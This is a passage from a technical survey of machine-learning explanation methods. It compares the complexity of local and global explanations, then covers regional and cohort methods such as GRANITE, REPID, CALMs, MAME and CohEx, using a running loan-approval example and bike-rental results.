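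Each feature appears alone in the last column, so only the full set of three shares a feature with every contrastive reason. This set is the global sufficient reason. The smallest global contrastive reasons are {1,2} and {1,3}, the smallest sets that share a feature with every sufficient reason. For example, changing an applicant's employment status and credit history could reverse any of this lender's decisions. Since there are two such sets, the smallest global contrastive reason, unlike the global sufficient reason, is not always unique.

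In principle, then, an analyst could work out the global answers from the local ones. This table covers all eight possible inputs, but one for 30 yes-or-no features would have to cover more than a billion.

### Linear models, decision trees and neural networks

Complexity theorists turn the search for a smallest sufficient reason into a yes-or-no question: is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) is the source of the local results below, and Bassan and colleagues added the global ones. All of these results are for binary features.

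| Model | Local question | Global question | Harder level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | In P | coNP-complete | Global |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | In P | Local |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete | Local |

The class Σ₂ᴾ contains the questions that would be in NP if a computer could answer any coNP question in one step. Most computer scientists believe its hardest questions are harder than any in NP or coNP.

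In a linear model, each feature adds a fixed number of points, so an analyst can rank the features for any one applicant. Suppose a scorecard adds 5 points for self-employment, 3 for a short history and 2 for heavy debt, and the lender refuses anyone with at least 6. An applicant with all three has 10. If only her self-employment is fixed and the other features can change, her score could fall to 5, and the lender would accept her. If her short history is fixed too, her score cannot fall below 8, so these two features are enough to guarantee refusal.

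Answering the global question for a linear model requires finding out whether each feature ever matters. Suppose another scorecard gives 3, 5, 9 and 14 points for four features and half a point for a fifth, and the lender refuses anyone above 17.25. The half point matters only if some of the other numbers add up to exactly 17, as 3 and 14 do. With a cutoff of 18.25 it would never matter, because no combination adds up to 18. Deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a target is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues use this construction to prove that the global question is coNP-complete.

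For a decision tree, the features on an applicant's path always form a sufficient reason, but it may not be the smallest. If the small lender's tree tested credit history before employment, the path for (0,1,1) would include both features, although employment status alone is enough. Finding the smallest reason can mean searching through many subsets of features. To find which features matter globally, the analyst only has to compare pairs of endings. A feature matters if two endings with different predictions have paths that conflict on that feature and no other. A tree with 64 endings has 2,016 pairs to check.

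For a neural network, the global question is intractable in the worst case, but it is easier than the local one. Even checking whether a set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete. The global question needs one such check per feature, so an analyst with 30 features could answer it with 30 runs of a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network for all inputs. Finding the smallest local reason could require checking a vast number of subsets.

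Whether the global or the local question is harder also depends on what the analyst asks. She can check whether a feature is necessary for one prediction of a network with yes-or-no inputs by flipping that feature and running the network again. Deciding whether the feature is necessary for every prediction is coNP-complete. Counting how many inputs keep their prediction when some features are fixed is about equally hard at both levels, for all three types of model.

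These are worst-case results, and practical problems may be much easier. If a scorecard's points have three decimals and total at most 50, there are at most 50,001 different scores, and a program can quickly work out which ones can occur. A local reason may also involve only a few features, and with 30 features there are only 4,525 sets of one to three to try. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) studies how such limits can make hard explanation problems tractable.

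For trees and networks, the local question is harder than the global one only because its answer must use the fewest possible features. If any irreducible reason is acceptable, an analyst can start with all the features and remove each one the guarantee does not need. This takes one check per feature, the same as for the global question. The order of removal can change the local answer but not the global one.

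Computing time also doesn't measure how readable the answer is. A global sufficient reason lists features but not how the model uses them. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* uses "global" for something more informative, a pattern of feature values that guarantees or prevents a prediction. "Salaried applicants are accepted" is such a pattern for the small lender, but it covers only half of the possible inputs, so it is intermediate in scope.

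### Allowing exceptions

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, point out that a strict global reason often includes nearly every feature, which makes it uninformative. If each of a lender's 30 features could affect the decision about just one conceivable applicant, the list would contain all 30. They therefore study reasons that need to hold only with a chosen probability δ:

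local: P(f(z) = f(x), given that z matches x on S) ≥ δ,

global: the average of that probability over all inputs x ≥ δ.

Suppose the small lender's eight types of applicant are equally common. Applicant (1,0,1) is refused, and 75% of applicants with her employment status are refused too. Among those who also share her long credit history, only 50% are refused. Adding a feature has lowered the probability of the same decision, so a set of features that fails the test can contain a smaller set that passes. Removing features one at a time therefore no longer reliably finds an irreducible local reason.

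The global average never falls when the analyst adds a feature. It is 81% for employment status alone, 88% for employment status with either other feature, and 100% for all three. With δ at 80%, the global explanation shrinks from three features to one. With δ at 85%, {1,2} and {1,3} both qualify and neither is reducible, so the answer is no longer unique.

Because the average behaves this way, removing features one at a time still works globally. For decision trees with independent features, finding an irreducible global reason takes polynomial time, while finding a local one is NP-hard. The same gap exists for neural networks and tree ensembles when the analyst computes the probabilities from a fixed dataset. In these cases, the global question is easier even when the reason doesn't have to use the fewest possible features.

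Using a dataset creates a problem, though, if no two applicants have exactly the same income. Each applicant then matches only herself on that feature, so income alone would pass the test at 100%, even if the model ignored it. An analyst should group such values into bands before computing the probabilities, and report the bands with the answer.

### Ensembles, additive models and Shapley values

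Exact local reasons are much harder to find for a tree ensemble than for a single tree. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove that finding the smallest such reason is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for ensembles of trees or linear models, and that it stays intractable even if every component is small. Using only a few trees makes some other questions tractable, such as whether a given set of features is sufficient. Three trees with 64 leaves each have at most 262,144 combinations of leaves to check, while 500 such trees have up to 64⁵⁰⁰. With linear models, combining just two makes local explanations intractable. The paper calls a model interpretable if a computer can explain it efficiently, so a combination of two short scorecards could fail that definition and still be easy for a person to read.

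For additive models, the difficulty of the global question depends on the type of feature. When each feature has a small fixed set of possible values, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) find the same pattern in *Additive Models Explained* as for linear models. Finding the smallest local reason takes polynomial time, but checking whether a feature ever matters is coNP-complete. With continuous features and smooth curves, that global check also takes polynomial time. The other features' total can then take every value between its minimum and maximum, so the analyst no longer has to search for combinations that add up to a particular number.

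This later result conflicts with a remark in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that the hardness for linear models also holds for continuous inputs. A linear model is an additive model whose curves are straight lines, so the result applies to it and the remark appears to be wrong. The claim that linear models are harder to explain globally should be limited to models with discrete features.

Shapley values do not show the same reversal. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) defines a global SHAP value as the average of the signed local values. With baseline or marginal masking, both local and global values take polynomial time to compute for linear regression, single decision trees, and tree ensembles that output a number. If the ensemble outputs a class, even the local values are NP-hard to compute. For a lender's 500-tree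 model, an analyst can therefore compute exact attributions far more easily for the summed score than for the yes-or-no decision.

Marzouk and colleagues also prove that, with baseline masking, the global value is at least as hard to compute as the local one, because an algorithm for the global value must work for any dataset, including one with a single record, where the average is that record's local value. With marginal masking and independent features, the signed average is zero for every feature, so computing it quickly is of little use.

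## Explaining regions by splitting the input space

In the simplified lending model, a short credit history has an effect of 20 points for the self-employed and 4 for the salaried, but the average effect does not show this difference. An analyst can read these conditions off a table when there are two features, but she needs a program to find them when there are 30.

Several programs do this by growing a decision tree. The tree groups applicants for whom the features have similar effects, even if their predictions are far apart, whereas the surrogate trees described earlier group applicants with similar predictions. Each leaf is a region, and the path to it gives the region's conditions.

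### The search procedure

Most of the methods follow the same steps:

1. Compute the individual effects for every case, for example an ICE curve for each applicant, and shift each curve so that its average height is zero.
2. Measure how far the curves lie from their average.
3. For every candidate condition, such as "self-employed" or "income below €30,000", divide the cases in two and measure again, comparing each curve with the average of its own part.
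4. Keep the condition that gives the smallest total.
5. Repeat within each part until a stopping rule applies.

GRANITE also prunes the finished tree, undoing splits that achieved too little to justify an extra region.

For ICE curves, the disagreement within a region Ω is

R(Ω) = Σ_z Σᵢ [hᵢ(z) − μ(z)]²,

where hᵢ is the centred curve of case i, μ is the average of the centred curves in Ω, and z runs over the values of the feature. This is the heterogeneity measure from earlier, squared and added up instead of averaged.

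In the lending model, the centred curves for credit history run from −2 to 2 for salaried applicants and from −10 to 10 for the self-employed. Their average runs from −6 to 6, so every curve is 4 points from it at both ends, a squared distance of 16. If half of each group is under 40, splitting the applicants at age 40 puts the same mixture of curves in both parts and leaves the squared distance at 16. Splitting on employment status reduces it to 0.

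The search is greedy, meaning it picks the best next split without looking further ahead. Suppose a higher income raises the output when two yes-or-no features agree and lowers it by the same amount when they differ. Splitting on either feature alone leaves rising and falling curves in both parts, so a search focused on income finds no benefit, even though making both splits would remove all the disagreement. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, suggest that looking several splits ahead might find better trees but would take more computing time.

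### What each method minimises

*REPID* applies this search to the ICE curves of one feature and uses the other features as candidates for splitting. One of its tests uses 500 simulated cases and the function

f = 0.2·x₁ − 8·x₂ + 8·x₂·[x₁ > 0] + 16·x₂·[x₃ = 0],

plus noise, where a bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it does not. The slope of x₂ is therefore 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on x₁ and x₃. Applied to a random forest trained on these cases, REPID split on x₃ first, which removed 83.5% of the disagreement among the curves for x₂. It then split both parts on x₁, which removed another 14%. It did not split on any of the three irrelevant features.

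Real data rarely divide so cleanly. For a random forest that predicts who survived the Titanic, REPID divided the passengers into regions to make the effect of age more consistent within each one. Among men from the middle and lower classes, predicted survival fell steeply with age until 20 to 30. Among women who had paid a high fare or travelled in the better classes, it was high at every age. Splitting removed 64% of the disagreement between passengers' curves, so many curves still differ from their region's average.

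REPID grows a separate tree for each feature, so an analyst who wants to explain 30 features may end up with 30 different sets of regions. GADGET, which *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* introduced, adds up the disagreement over several features and grows one tree for all of them. It also works with other kinds of effect, provided that the individual effect of feature j contains only terms that involve j:

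h(xⱼ, x₋ⱼ) = gⱼ(xⱼ) + (interactions between j and other features).

The main effect gⱼ is the same for every case, so subtracting the average cancels it and leaves only interactions. This holds for centred ICE curves, SHAP values and the small changes that make up an ALE plot. It does not hold for uncentred ICE curves, where one curve can be higher than another simply because the applicant has more debt. The GADGET paper proves that enough splits will bring the disagreement to zero if the candidate splitting features include every feature that interacts with the features being explained.

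The kind of effect matters when features are correlated. In one simulation, the slope of x₁ was 3 when x₃ was positive and −3 otherwise. With independent features, the ICE version of GADGET split almost exactly at x₃ = 0 and removed 98% of the disagreement for x₁. With x₁ and x₃ strongly correlated, the ICE curves ran through combinations of values absent from the training data. The ALE version avoided these combinations and still found the right feature and roughly the right threshold. In the SHAP version, each split changes the reference data, so the software should recompute the SHAP values every time. Skipping this step is faster but makes the search less likely to detect interactions among many features.

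Laberge and colleagues show that PDPs, SHAP values and permutation importance disagree only if the model contains interactions. Their FD-Trees (functional decomposition trees) therefore look for regions in which the model is nearly additive, so that one tree serves all three methods. One version minimises the squared error that results from leaving out the interactions:

E[(f(x) − additive part of f(x))²].

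Another criterion minimises the squared difference between PDP values and a form of permutation importance based on predictions instead of losses. Laberge and colleagues also prove that GADGET's criterion for ICE curves belongs to the same family. They compared the three criteria on six datasets, at the local and global levels. The differences were statistically significant in seven of the twelve comparisons, and in all seven the criterion based on PDPs and permutation importance left the least disagreement.

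One of the datasets records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Every FD-Tree fitted to a random forest on these data began by separating husbands and wives from everyone else. Being young lowered the prediction in both groups, but by more for married people, and being old lowered it only for married people.

Laberge and Ahmad, in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, group features instead of dividing up the inputs. They prove that the remaining disagreements come from interactions between groups, so grouping features that interact reduces these disagreements. Such an explanation can still cover every applicant, but in less detail. A lender that grouped credit history with employment status would have one consistent score for the pair and no separate score for either.

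Transformation trees, which Christoph Molnar and colleagues proposed in 2023, deal with correlation instead of interactions. According to Herbinger and colleagues, the trees are meant to find regions where the distribution of one chosen feature no longer depends on the other features. Shuffling that feature within such a region creates few impossible cases. Permutation importance then agrees with conditional importance, a variant that draws replacement values only from cases that are otherwise similar.

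### GRANITE's general account

Herbinger and colleagues treat all these methods as special cases of one problem. Their framework, GRANITE, takes two explanations with the same behaviour, for example two explanations of individual outputs, that differ in how they mask features or in how they count interactions. The disagreement in a region is

R(Ω) = average over x in Ω of Σᵢ ℓ(φ₁(i) − φ₂(i)),

where φ₁(i) and φ₂(i) are the two attributions for feature i and ℓ is, for example, the square. Both explanations use only the cases in Ω as reference data. GRANITE looks for the division into regions with the smallest total disagreement.

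If the two explanations use the same masking, their difference consists entirely of interactions:

φ₁(i) − φ₂(i) = Σ_S [w₁(S) − w₂(S)] · Δ(S),

where S runs over the groups of two or more features that include i, and Δ(S) is the part of the output that belongs to that group alone. The weight w(S) is 0 for a pure effect, 1/|S| for a partial effect and 1 for a full effect. For a refused applicant in the lending model, Δ is 4 points, and the attributions for her credit history are 6, 8 and 10. Among self-employed applicants alone, there is no interaction left, and all three attributions are 10.

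A second theorem connects the levels of explanation. If the features are independent and ℓ is the square, the average disagreement between full and pure effects on individual outputs equals the disagreement between full and pure importance for output variance, summed over features. In the lending model, the variance scores for credit history were 52 and 36, and the difference of 16 is the squared distance that the search found among the ICE curves. Regions that reconcile the per-prediction explanations therefore also reconcile the global scores. With correlated features, the equality may not hold, and an analyst may get different regions depending on which level of explanation she chooses.

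When the explanations differ in masking, the difference comes from dependence between features. For explanations of individual outputs, it equals what the same interaction step gives when applied to

δ(x, S) = E[(w − 1) · f(x_S, X_rest)],

where S is the set of known features, the average is over the marginal distribution of the rest, and w is the ratio of the conditional to the marginal probability of their values. Suppose that 80% of applicants with short histories are self-employed, compared with 50% of all applicants. Once the analyst knows that an applicant has a short history, conditional masking predicts 0.8 · 32 + 0.2 · 12 = 28%, and marginal masking predicts 22%. The ratio w is 1.6 for the self-employed and 0.4 for the salaried, which gives δ = 0.5 · 0.6 · 32 − 0.5 · 0.6 · 12 = 6 points, the whole difference. In a region where the features are independent, w is 1 everywhere and δ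 is zero.

The tree-based methods fit into this scheme as follows:

| Method | Explanations it reconciles | Cause of disagreement | Features per tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPID | ICE and PDP | Interactions | One |
| GADGET | ICE, SHAP or ALE effects and their regional averages | Interactions | Several |
| FD-Trees | PDP, SHAP and permutation importance | Interactions | All |
| Transformation trees | Conditional and permutation importance | Dependence | One |
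| GRANITE | Any two that differ in masking or in counting interactions | Either | All, or groups of features |

Methods that cluster similar explanations, such as VINE, also fit, but they don't find their regions by splitting.

### Bike rentals by working day

Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on hourly bike rentals in Washington, using ten features for the time and the weather. They trained three kinds of model, learned the regions on training data and measured the remaining disagreement on test data, averaging over five runs. For gradient boosting, these percentages of the original disagreement remained:

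| Explanations compared | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE and PDP | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Permutation importance and its pure counterpart | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| PDP and its conditional counterpart | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Permutation and conditional importance | 26% | 6% | 3% |

A tree of depth 3 has at most eight regions. At that depth, 3% of the disagreement between ICE and PDP remained for the neural network and 4% for the random forest.

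Herbinger and colleagues applied GRANITE to 1,000 test cases and a gradient boosting model. It produced three regions, based on the hour and whether the day was a working day. The daytime curves for the hour showed the familiar contrast between rush-hour peaks on working days and a single peak on days off, here in the afternoon. Early in the morning on working days, every curve was flat, so none of the features made much difference to the prediction. The global curves could not show this because they average over all hours and days.

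Some disagreement remained because temperature, hour and working day interact. Herbinger and colleagues then let the explanation include pairs of features, so GRANITE had to remove only interactions among three or more features. It now split on working day alone. A plot of hour and temperature for each kind of day showed that temperature mattered less in the morning and at night. It mattered most in the afternoon on days off and at commuting times on working days.

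In the same data, permutation importance ranked working day second, while conditional importance gave it no importance because the day of the week and the holiday calendar already determine it. Within the regions, neither method gave it any importance. It is still important, because it helps define the regions.

### Choosing the depth, the region size and the penalty

Each extra level of the tree can double the number of regions, and every region needs its own set of curves. REPID limits this growth by making a further split only if its gain is at least a chosen share of the gain from the split above it. GRANITE instead minimises

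Σₖ R(Ωₖ) + α·K,

where K is the number of regions and α is a penalty for each one. A split that adds one region survives pruning only if it reduces the disagreement by at least α. The default is 0.05. Because α is on the same scale as the disagreement, a value that suits one measure may be far too strict or too lenient for another.

By default, GRANITE requires at least 20 cases in each region, which is a small number for estimating an average. If individual effects within a region still have a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of 20 cases has a standard error of about 1.8 points. A lender publishing regional figures would need larger regions, or should at least report the number of applicants in each.

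GADGET also lets the analyst choose which features may define regions. She could allow employment status and age but exclude an engineered score that regulators would not recognise. But if the excluded score causes an interaction, some disagreement may remain no matter how deep the tree grows.

### Signs of a bad partition

Regions work best when effects change abruptly. Suppose the model is f = x₁·x₂ and x₂ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the slope of x₁'s effect changes gradually with x₂. Dividing x₂ into K equal ranges leaves 1/K² of the disagreement, or 25% with two regions, 6% with four and 2% with eight. If only the sign of x₂ mattered, two regions would remove all of it. A steady decline in disagreement, like the one in the bike-rental results, is therefore compatible with smooth effects, and the boundaries may be arbitrary points in a gradual change.

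Herbinger and colleagues ran into this problem with a simulated robot arm that has eight joints. GRANITE returned eight regions, which with eight features meant 64 curves. When they allowed pairs of features, it returned four regions. The combined effect of two of the angles had opposite signs in two of these regions, which showed that at least one other angle was involved.

Laberge and colleagues found that even random trees reduced disagreement, so lower disagreement does not prove that a partition is good, either. Cases in a small region have more similar predictions, so there is less to attribute and less to disagree about. Laberge and colleagues therefore compared FD-Trees with random trees and with ordinary decision trees fitted to the model's output. The ordinary trees produced the smallest attributions, but FD-Trees reduced disagreement the most. The GRANITE percentages are relative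 to the undivided data, so they don't show how much a random tree would have achieved.

Another warning sign is a split that does not recur on new data. All the FD-Trees for bike rentals split on working day first, but their later splits differed. Ties are one cause, as with the lender's one-test surrogate tree. Splitting on credit history removes the interaction as completely as splitting on employment status, so a slightly different sample could reverse the choice. An analyst should rerun the search on several samples and report only the conditions that keep appearing.

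The search can also find interactions that the model picked up from noise. The GADGET paper proposes a test for this. The test shuffles the outcomes, retrains the model and measures the heterogeneity that arises when there is nothing to learn. After many repetitions, it keeps only the features whose actual heterogeneity is unusually high by comparison. An outside auditor usually can't run this test because it requires retraining the model.

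Memory limits how many cases GRANITE and FD-Trees can use. Both methods combine each feature's value from every case with the other features' values from every other case, and store the resulting predictions. They can then test splits without running the model again, but the storage grows with the square of the number of cases. For 30 features, 1,000 applicants require 30 million predictions, while 10,000 require 3 billion, or about 24 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Laberge and colleagues therefore used samples of 600 cases, and Herbinger and colleagues used 1,000 to 2,000. A group that makes up 1% of applicants would have about ten members in a sample of 1,000, fewer than the minimum of 20, so GRANITE could not give it its own region. An auditor concerned about a small group should include more of its members in the sample.

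Finally, a tree may split on the feature that a plot displays. The curve then jumps at the boundary between regions, but Laberge and colleagues warn that the jump comes from using separate reference data on each side, so the model itself may be smooth there.

### Building regions into the predictor

A lender that is free to replace its model can make the regions part of the new one. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* proposes conditionally additive local models (CALMs), which add up one curve per feature but let the other features determine which curve applies:

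g(E[Y | x]) = β₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ^(rᵢ)(xᵢ).

Here β₀ is a constant, rᵢ is the region chosen for feature i, and g converts probabilities to a scale on which contributions add up. For numerical outcomes, g leaves the prediction unchanged. The curves are the model's actual calculation, so they are faithful to the model.

Training starts with a black box, XGBoost by default. For each feature whose heterogeneity in that model is at or above the median, the software grows a tree like REPID's. Two interacting features often produce two trees that describe the same interaction, so the software keeps only the trees that noticeably improve an additive imitation of the black box. It then fits the curves to the original data without using the black box. Because the features have separate trees, a feature without interactions keeps a single curve. In the bike-rental model, humidity has one curve, while the hour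 has different curves for working days and days off.

The paper tests CALMs on 24 datasets against additive models, additive models with pairwise terms, and XGBoost. It counts a difference only if it exceeds the variation between five test splits:

| Compared with | Regression: level or better | Regression: worse | Classification: level or better | Classification: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 14 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
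| Additive model with pairs | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| XGBoost | 3 | 11 | 6 | 4 |

CALMs outperformed the additive model on 8 of the regression datasets and 3 of the classification datasets. Where XGBoost outperformed the additive model, CALMs with trees of depth 2 closed a median of 37% of the gap in regression and 31% in classification. At depth 3, the medians rose to 49% and 41%, but the number of interactions to read roughly doubled in regression. A lender using CALMs would therefore often gain some accuracy over a simple additive model, but would probably not match a black box.

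Simulations show that the remaining gap comes from effects that change smoothly. When the signs of two features determined the curve of a third, a CALM explained 99% of the variation in the outcome, compared with 71% for pairwise terms and 48% for a plain additive model. When the effect changed smoothly, the CALM had to approximate it with four ranges and explained 95.8%, slightly less than the 97.2% for pairwise terms.

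The bike-rental CALM adds 246 rentals to its prediction at 8 a.m. on working days and subtracts 122 at that hour on days off. Moving from 8 to 10 a.m. lowers the prediction by 353 on a working day and raises it by 134 on a day off, whatever the weather. The effect of changing the hour is harder to read when the hour also determines which curves the model uses for other features. Between 6 and 7 a.m., the model switches to different curves for temperature and year, which adds between 36 and 334 rentals on top of the change in the hour's own curve. The plots mark such points with a dotted line and an arrow showing the direction of the jump.

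In one study, 25 participants correctly answered 54% of questions about the effect of the hour when they used a CALM's curves and 34% when they used a pairwise model's heatmaps. The study did not counterbalance the order of the two formats, so practice may account for part of the difference.

*Interpretability-by-Design* also measures how often the regions recur across five overlapping training samples. Of 376 features, 71% had the same tree structure in all five samples, and 81% had the same structure in at least four. Features that never split count as agreement, so the trees that do split probably recur less often than these figures indicate. When a condition recurred in at least three samples, its threshold usually moved little, by a median of 0.08 standard deviations of the feature.

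## Explaining groups by clustering similar explanations

A splitting tree starts from conditions, such as "self-employed", and checks whether the cases that meet each condition have similar explanations. An analyst can also work in the opposite direction by computing an explanation for every case, clustering similar explanations, and then looking for what the cases in each cluster have in common.

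### Clusters of ICE curves

VINE clusters ICE curves, one feature at a time. Britton compares the curves by their slopes, because comparing their heights grouped curves that looked nothing alike. A standard clustering algorithm merges the most similar curves into a few clusters. To describe a cluster, VINE fits a decision tree with a single test that separates the cluster's members from the rest. If two clusters have tests on the same feature in the same direction, with thresholds within 5% of the feature's range, VINE merges them. The chart shows each cluster's average curve next to the PDP.

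In the small lending model, the curves for credit history rise by 20 points for the self-employed and by 4 for the salaried, so a single test on employment status describes both clusters perfectly. Often one test is not enough. Suppose that half of each group is under 40, and that the curves rose by 20 points only for self-employed applicants under 40 and by 4 for everyone else. The best single test for the steep cluster would be "self-employed" or "under 40". Either one covers twice as many people as the cluster contains, so half of the people who fit the description would be told 20 points when their own figure was 4.

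On bike rental data, VINE showed that ridership rises especially sharply on warm winter days, a pattern missing from the PDP. It also showed low predictions for spring days between July and December. No such days exist, so the model was extrapolating. Britton suggests using such a finding to debug the model, for example by dropping one of the two correlated features.

Britton also tested how well a reader could rebuild the model's predictions by adding up the curves. VINE's curves beat PDPs on all three datasets. On two, they also beat each case's own ICE curves, which is surprising because an ICE curve is more specific than a cluster's average. He suspects that averaging removes instabilities caused by extrapolation.

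Double counting may contribute too. If each curve is shifted so that its average is zero, the curve values for a refused applicant can be added to the overall average of 16% to estimate her prediction. Her ICE curves give 16 + 10 + 10 = 36%, while the PDPs give 16 + 6 + 6 = 28%. Her actual prediction is 32%, because the PDPs leave out the 4-point interaction and the ICE curves count it twice. Using separate curves for only one of the two features gives 16 + 10 + 6 = 32%, which matches the actual prediction. A reader who adds up regional curves should therefore check that no two plots include the same interaction.

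### MAME and its tree of explanations

VINE fixes the explanations before it clusters them. Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020), in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, fit the explanations and the clusters together. Their method, MAME, gives each case i a list of coefficients θᵢ and minimises

Σᵢ Σ_z ψ(xᵢ, z) · [f(z) − g(z)ᵀθᵢ]² + Σᵢ αᵢ‖θᵢ‖₁ + β Σ_{i<j} wᵢⱼ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖₂.

- The part with ψ measures local fidelity. As in LIME, z runs over variations of case i, and ψ gives more weight to those close to it. The function g can transform each feature, so that effects need not be straight lines.
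- The part with α adds up the absolute sizes of the coefficients. This penalty pushes small coefficients to exactly zero, which keeps each explanation short.
- The part with β penalises differences between explanations. The weight wᵢⱼ sets how strongly cases i and j attract each other, and a weight of zero removes the link.

When β is zero, each case gets a separate LIME explanation. As β grows, the explanations become more similar and merge. When β is large enough, all linked cases share a single global explanation.

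Suppose LIME gives a short credit history 20 points for a self-employed applicant and 4 for a salaried one. If fidelity is simply the squared distance from those figures, MAME minimises

(θ₁ − 20)² + (θ₂ − 4)² + β|θ₁ − θ₂|.

At β = 8, the coefficients are 16 and 8. At β = 16 and above, both are 12, the average effect. Because 16 and 8 fit neither applicant, MAME refits each group with β set to zero after forming the groups. If the two applicants are in separate groups, this restores the coefficients to 20 and 4.

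According to a lemma in the paper, raising β never moves two linked explanations further apart, so cases that merge at one level stay together at all higher levels. The levels therefore form a tree, with single cases as leaves and the whole dataset as the root. The software raises β in small steps, so there can be hundreds of levels, and someone has to choose which one to read.

The weights also matter. In their tests on public data, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues linked each case to those with the next higher and next lower predictions, assuming that similar predictions have similar explanations. This assumption fails for the lender's model, which predicts 12% for both salaried applicants with short histories and self-employed applicants with long ones, but for different reasons.

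In a case study, MAME explained a neural network that predicted pump failures from sensor readings of 2,500 oil wells. The analysts chose a level with four clusters because the data had four prominent manufacturers. An industry expert found two of the clusters meaningful. Both contained mostly the same type of pump, but one had pumps from two manufacturers with a better record, and the other had pumps from the remaining manufacturers. In another run, the expert specified which pumps should have similar explanations, and MAME set the weights accordingly. Two large clusters then separated pumps that were producing oil from those that weren't, while two small clusters remained mixed. The expert interpreted only half of the clusters in each run, and did so after the clustering, so the case study shows that MAME can produce plausible groups but not how often it does.

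The user study was more controlled. Thirty data scientists from three companies played loan officers, using the FICO data without the external risk estimate. Ten saw clusters from MAME, ten from SP-LIME, and ten from a "Two Step" method, which applies MAME's grouping penalty to finished LIME explanations without checking them against the black box again. For each of ten applicants, participants chose the most similar cluster and guessed the repayment probability that the black box had predicted.

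MAME users' guesses had a mean squared error of about 0.036, or a typical error of 19 percentage points. They chose the right cluster for 7 of the 10 applicants on average, compared with fewer than 3 in the other arms. Random guessing among four clusters would get 2.5 right, so the other participants had learned almost nothing about which cluster an applicant belonged to. The display also showed the average prediction for each cluster, so anyone who found the right cluster had a good starting point for guessing the probability.

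Participants in all three arms saw four clusters, so the study compares ways of forming groups. It does not show whether group explanations help more than a single global explanation or a separate explanation for each applicant.

### Keeping outside behaviour out of a cohort

Another drawback of averaging finished explanations within a group is that the average can change even when the model's predictions for that group do not. Among the lender's self-employed applicants, credit history has SHAP values of 8 and −8, an average size of 8 points. Suppose the lender changes its model only for salaried applicants with short histories, raising their predicted risk from 12% to 28%. The SHAP values for the self-employed become 10 and −10 because SHAP compares them with all applicants, including the salaried.

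Meng and colleagues, who developed CohEx, call the missing property cohort locality: two models that behave identically within a cohort should receive the same explanation there. To measure it, they randomise some of the model's outputs outside the cohort and record how far the cohort's explanation moves. They also want cohorts to have these properties:

- The explanations of individual members are close to the cohort's explanation.
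- There are few cohorts.
- The cohorts occupy separate parts of the input space.
- Repeated runs produce similar cohorts, and adding one case to a cohort barely changes its explanation.

Restricting the reference data to the cohort solves the problem in the lending example. Compared only with other self-employed people, the applicants have SHAP values of 10 and −10 both before and after the change. But the explanations now depend on who is in the cohort, while the choice of cohort depends on the explanations. CohEx handles this with a loop:

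1. Pick k cases at random as centres and assign every other case to the nearest one.
2. Recompute each case's explanation using only data from its cohort, and average the explanations within each cohort.
3. Add or remove centres to find cohorts whose members have more similar explanations.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the result stops improving.

CohEx runs the loop from several random starts and keeps the best result, which is the one with the lowest value of

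(1/n) Σⱼ Σ_{x in cohort j} ‖ω(Xⱼ, x) − eⱼ‖² + λ · √max((k − k\*)/n, 0).

Here ω(Xⱼ, x) is the explanation of case x computed from cohort j's data, eⱼ is the cohort's average, and λ sets the penalty for having more than the requested number of cohorts, k\*. Meng and colleagues say that requesting one cohort gives a global explanation and requesting as many cohorts as cases gives local ones. The second claim fails for SHAP, because an applicant compared only with herself has an attribution of zero for every feature. Small cohorts can therefore score well because there is little to attribute, as Laberge and colleagues found with small regions.

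In a simulated medical example, CohEx was the only method tested that found a group of patients for whom family history mattered more than age. Ordinary LIME ranked age higher for almost every patient, so no regrouping of the original explanations could have revealed that group. For an XGBoost model of bike rentals, with four cohorts and SHAP values, the results were:

| Method | Distance of members from cohort explanation | Change when outside behaviour changes | Agreement between runs | Change when a case joins |
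|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 0.66 | 3.60 | 80% | 3.08 |
| REPID, adapted to SHAP | 1.16 | 2.53 | 100% | 2.11 |
| Clustering once, without the loop | 0.48 | 3.19 | 39% | 2.60 |
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 44% | 0.10 |

Lower values are better, except for agreement between runs. CohEx performs best on the properties it was designed to have, but its cohorts vary considerably between runs. Meng and colleagues attribute this to trial and error in the search and list it as a limitation.

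Cohort locality is not always desirable. If a regulator asks why self-employed applicants receive higher predictions than others, the answer should include how the model treats the others. An average of SHAP values measured against all applicants suits this question better, because employment status gets no attribution when the self-employed are compared only with each other.

*Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (Cavus, Stando and Biecek, 2023) averages SHAP values within predefined groups and uses "glocal" to mean an explanation for a group of observations. It lists other authors who use the word for combining local and global views, or for building a global explanation out of local ones. "Glocal" may therefore describe the scope of an explanation or only how it was produced, and anyone classifying a glocal method needs to check which.

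### Merging rules

Some local methods explain a prediction with a rule instead of a set of numbers. GLocalX, which Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021) developed, starts with one rule per case and merges similar rules step by step. Two rules are similar if they cover many of the same cases:

similarity = (cases covered by both rules) / (cases covered by at least one).

When rules agree on the outcome, GLocalX joins them. It keeps the features they share, widens the ranges and drops the other conditions. Suppose these rules both lead to refusal:

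- Self-employed, with debt above €10,000.
- Self-employed, with debt above €8,000 and a short credit history.

The joined rule predicts refusal for everyone who is self-employed with debt above €8,000. This includes people with long histories and debts of €9,000, whom neither original rule covered, and its prediction for them may be wrong.

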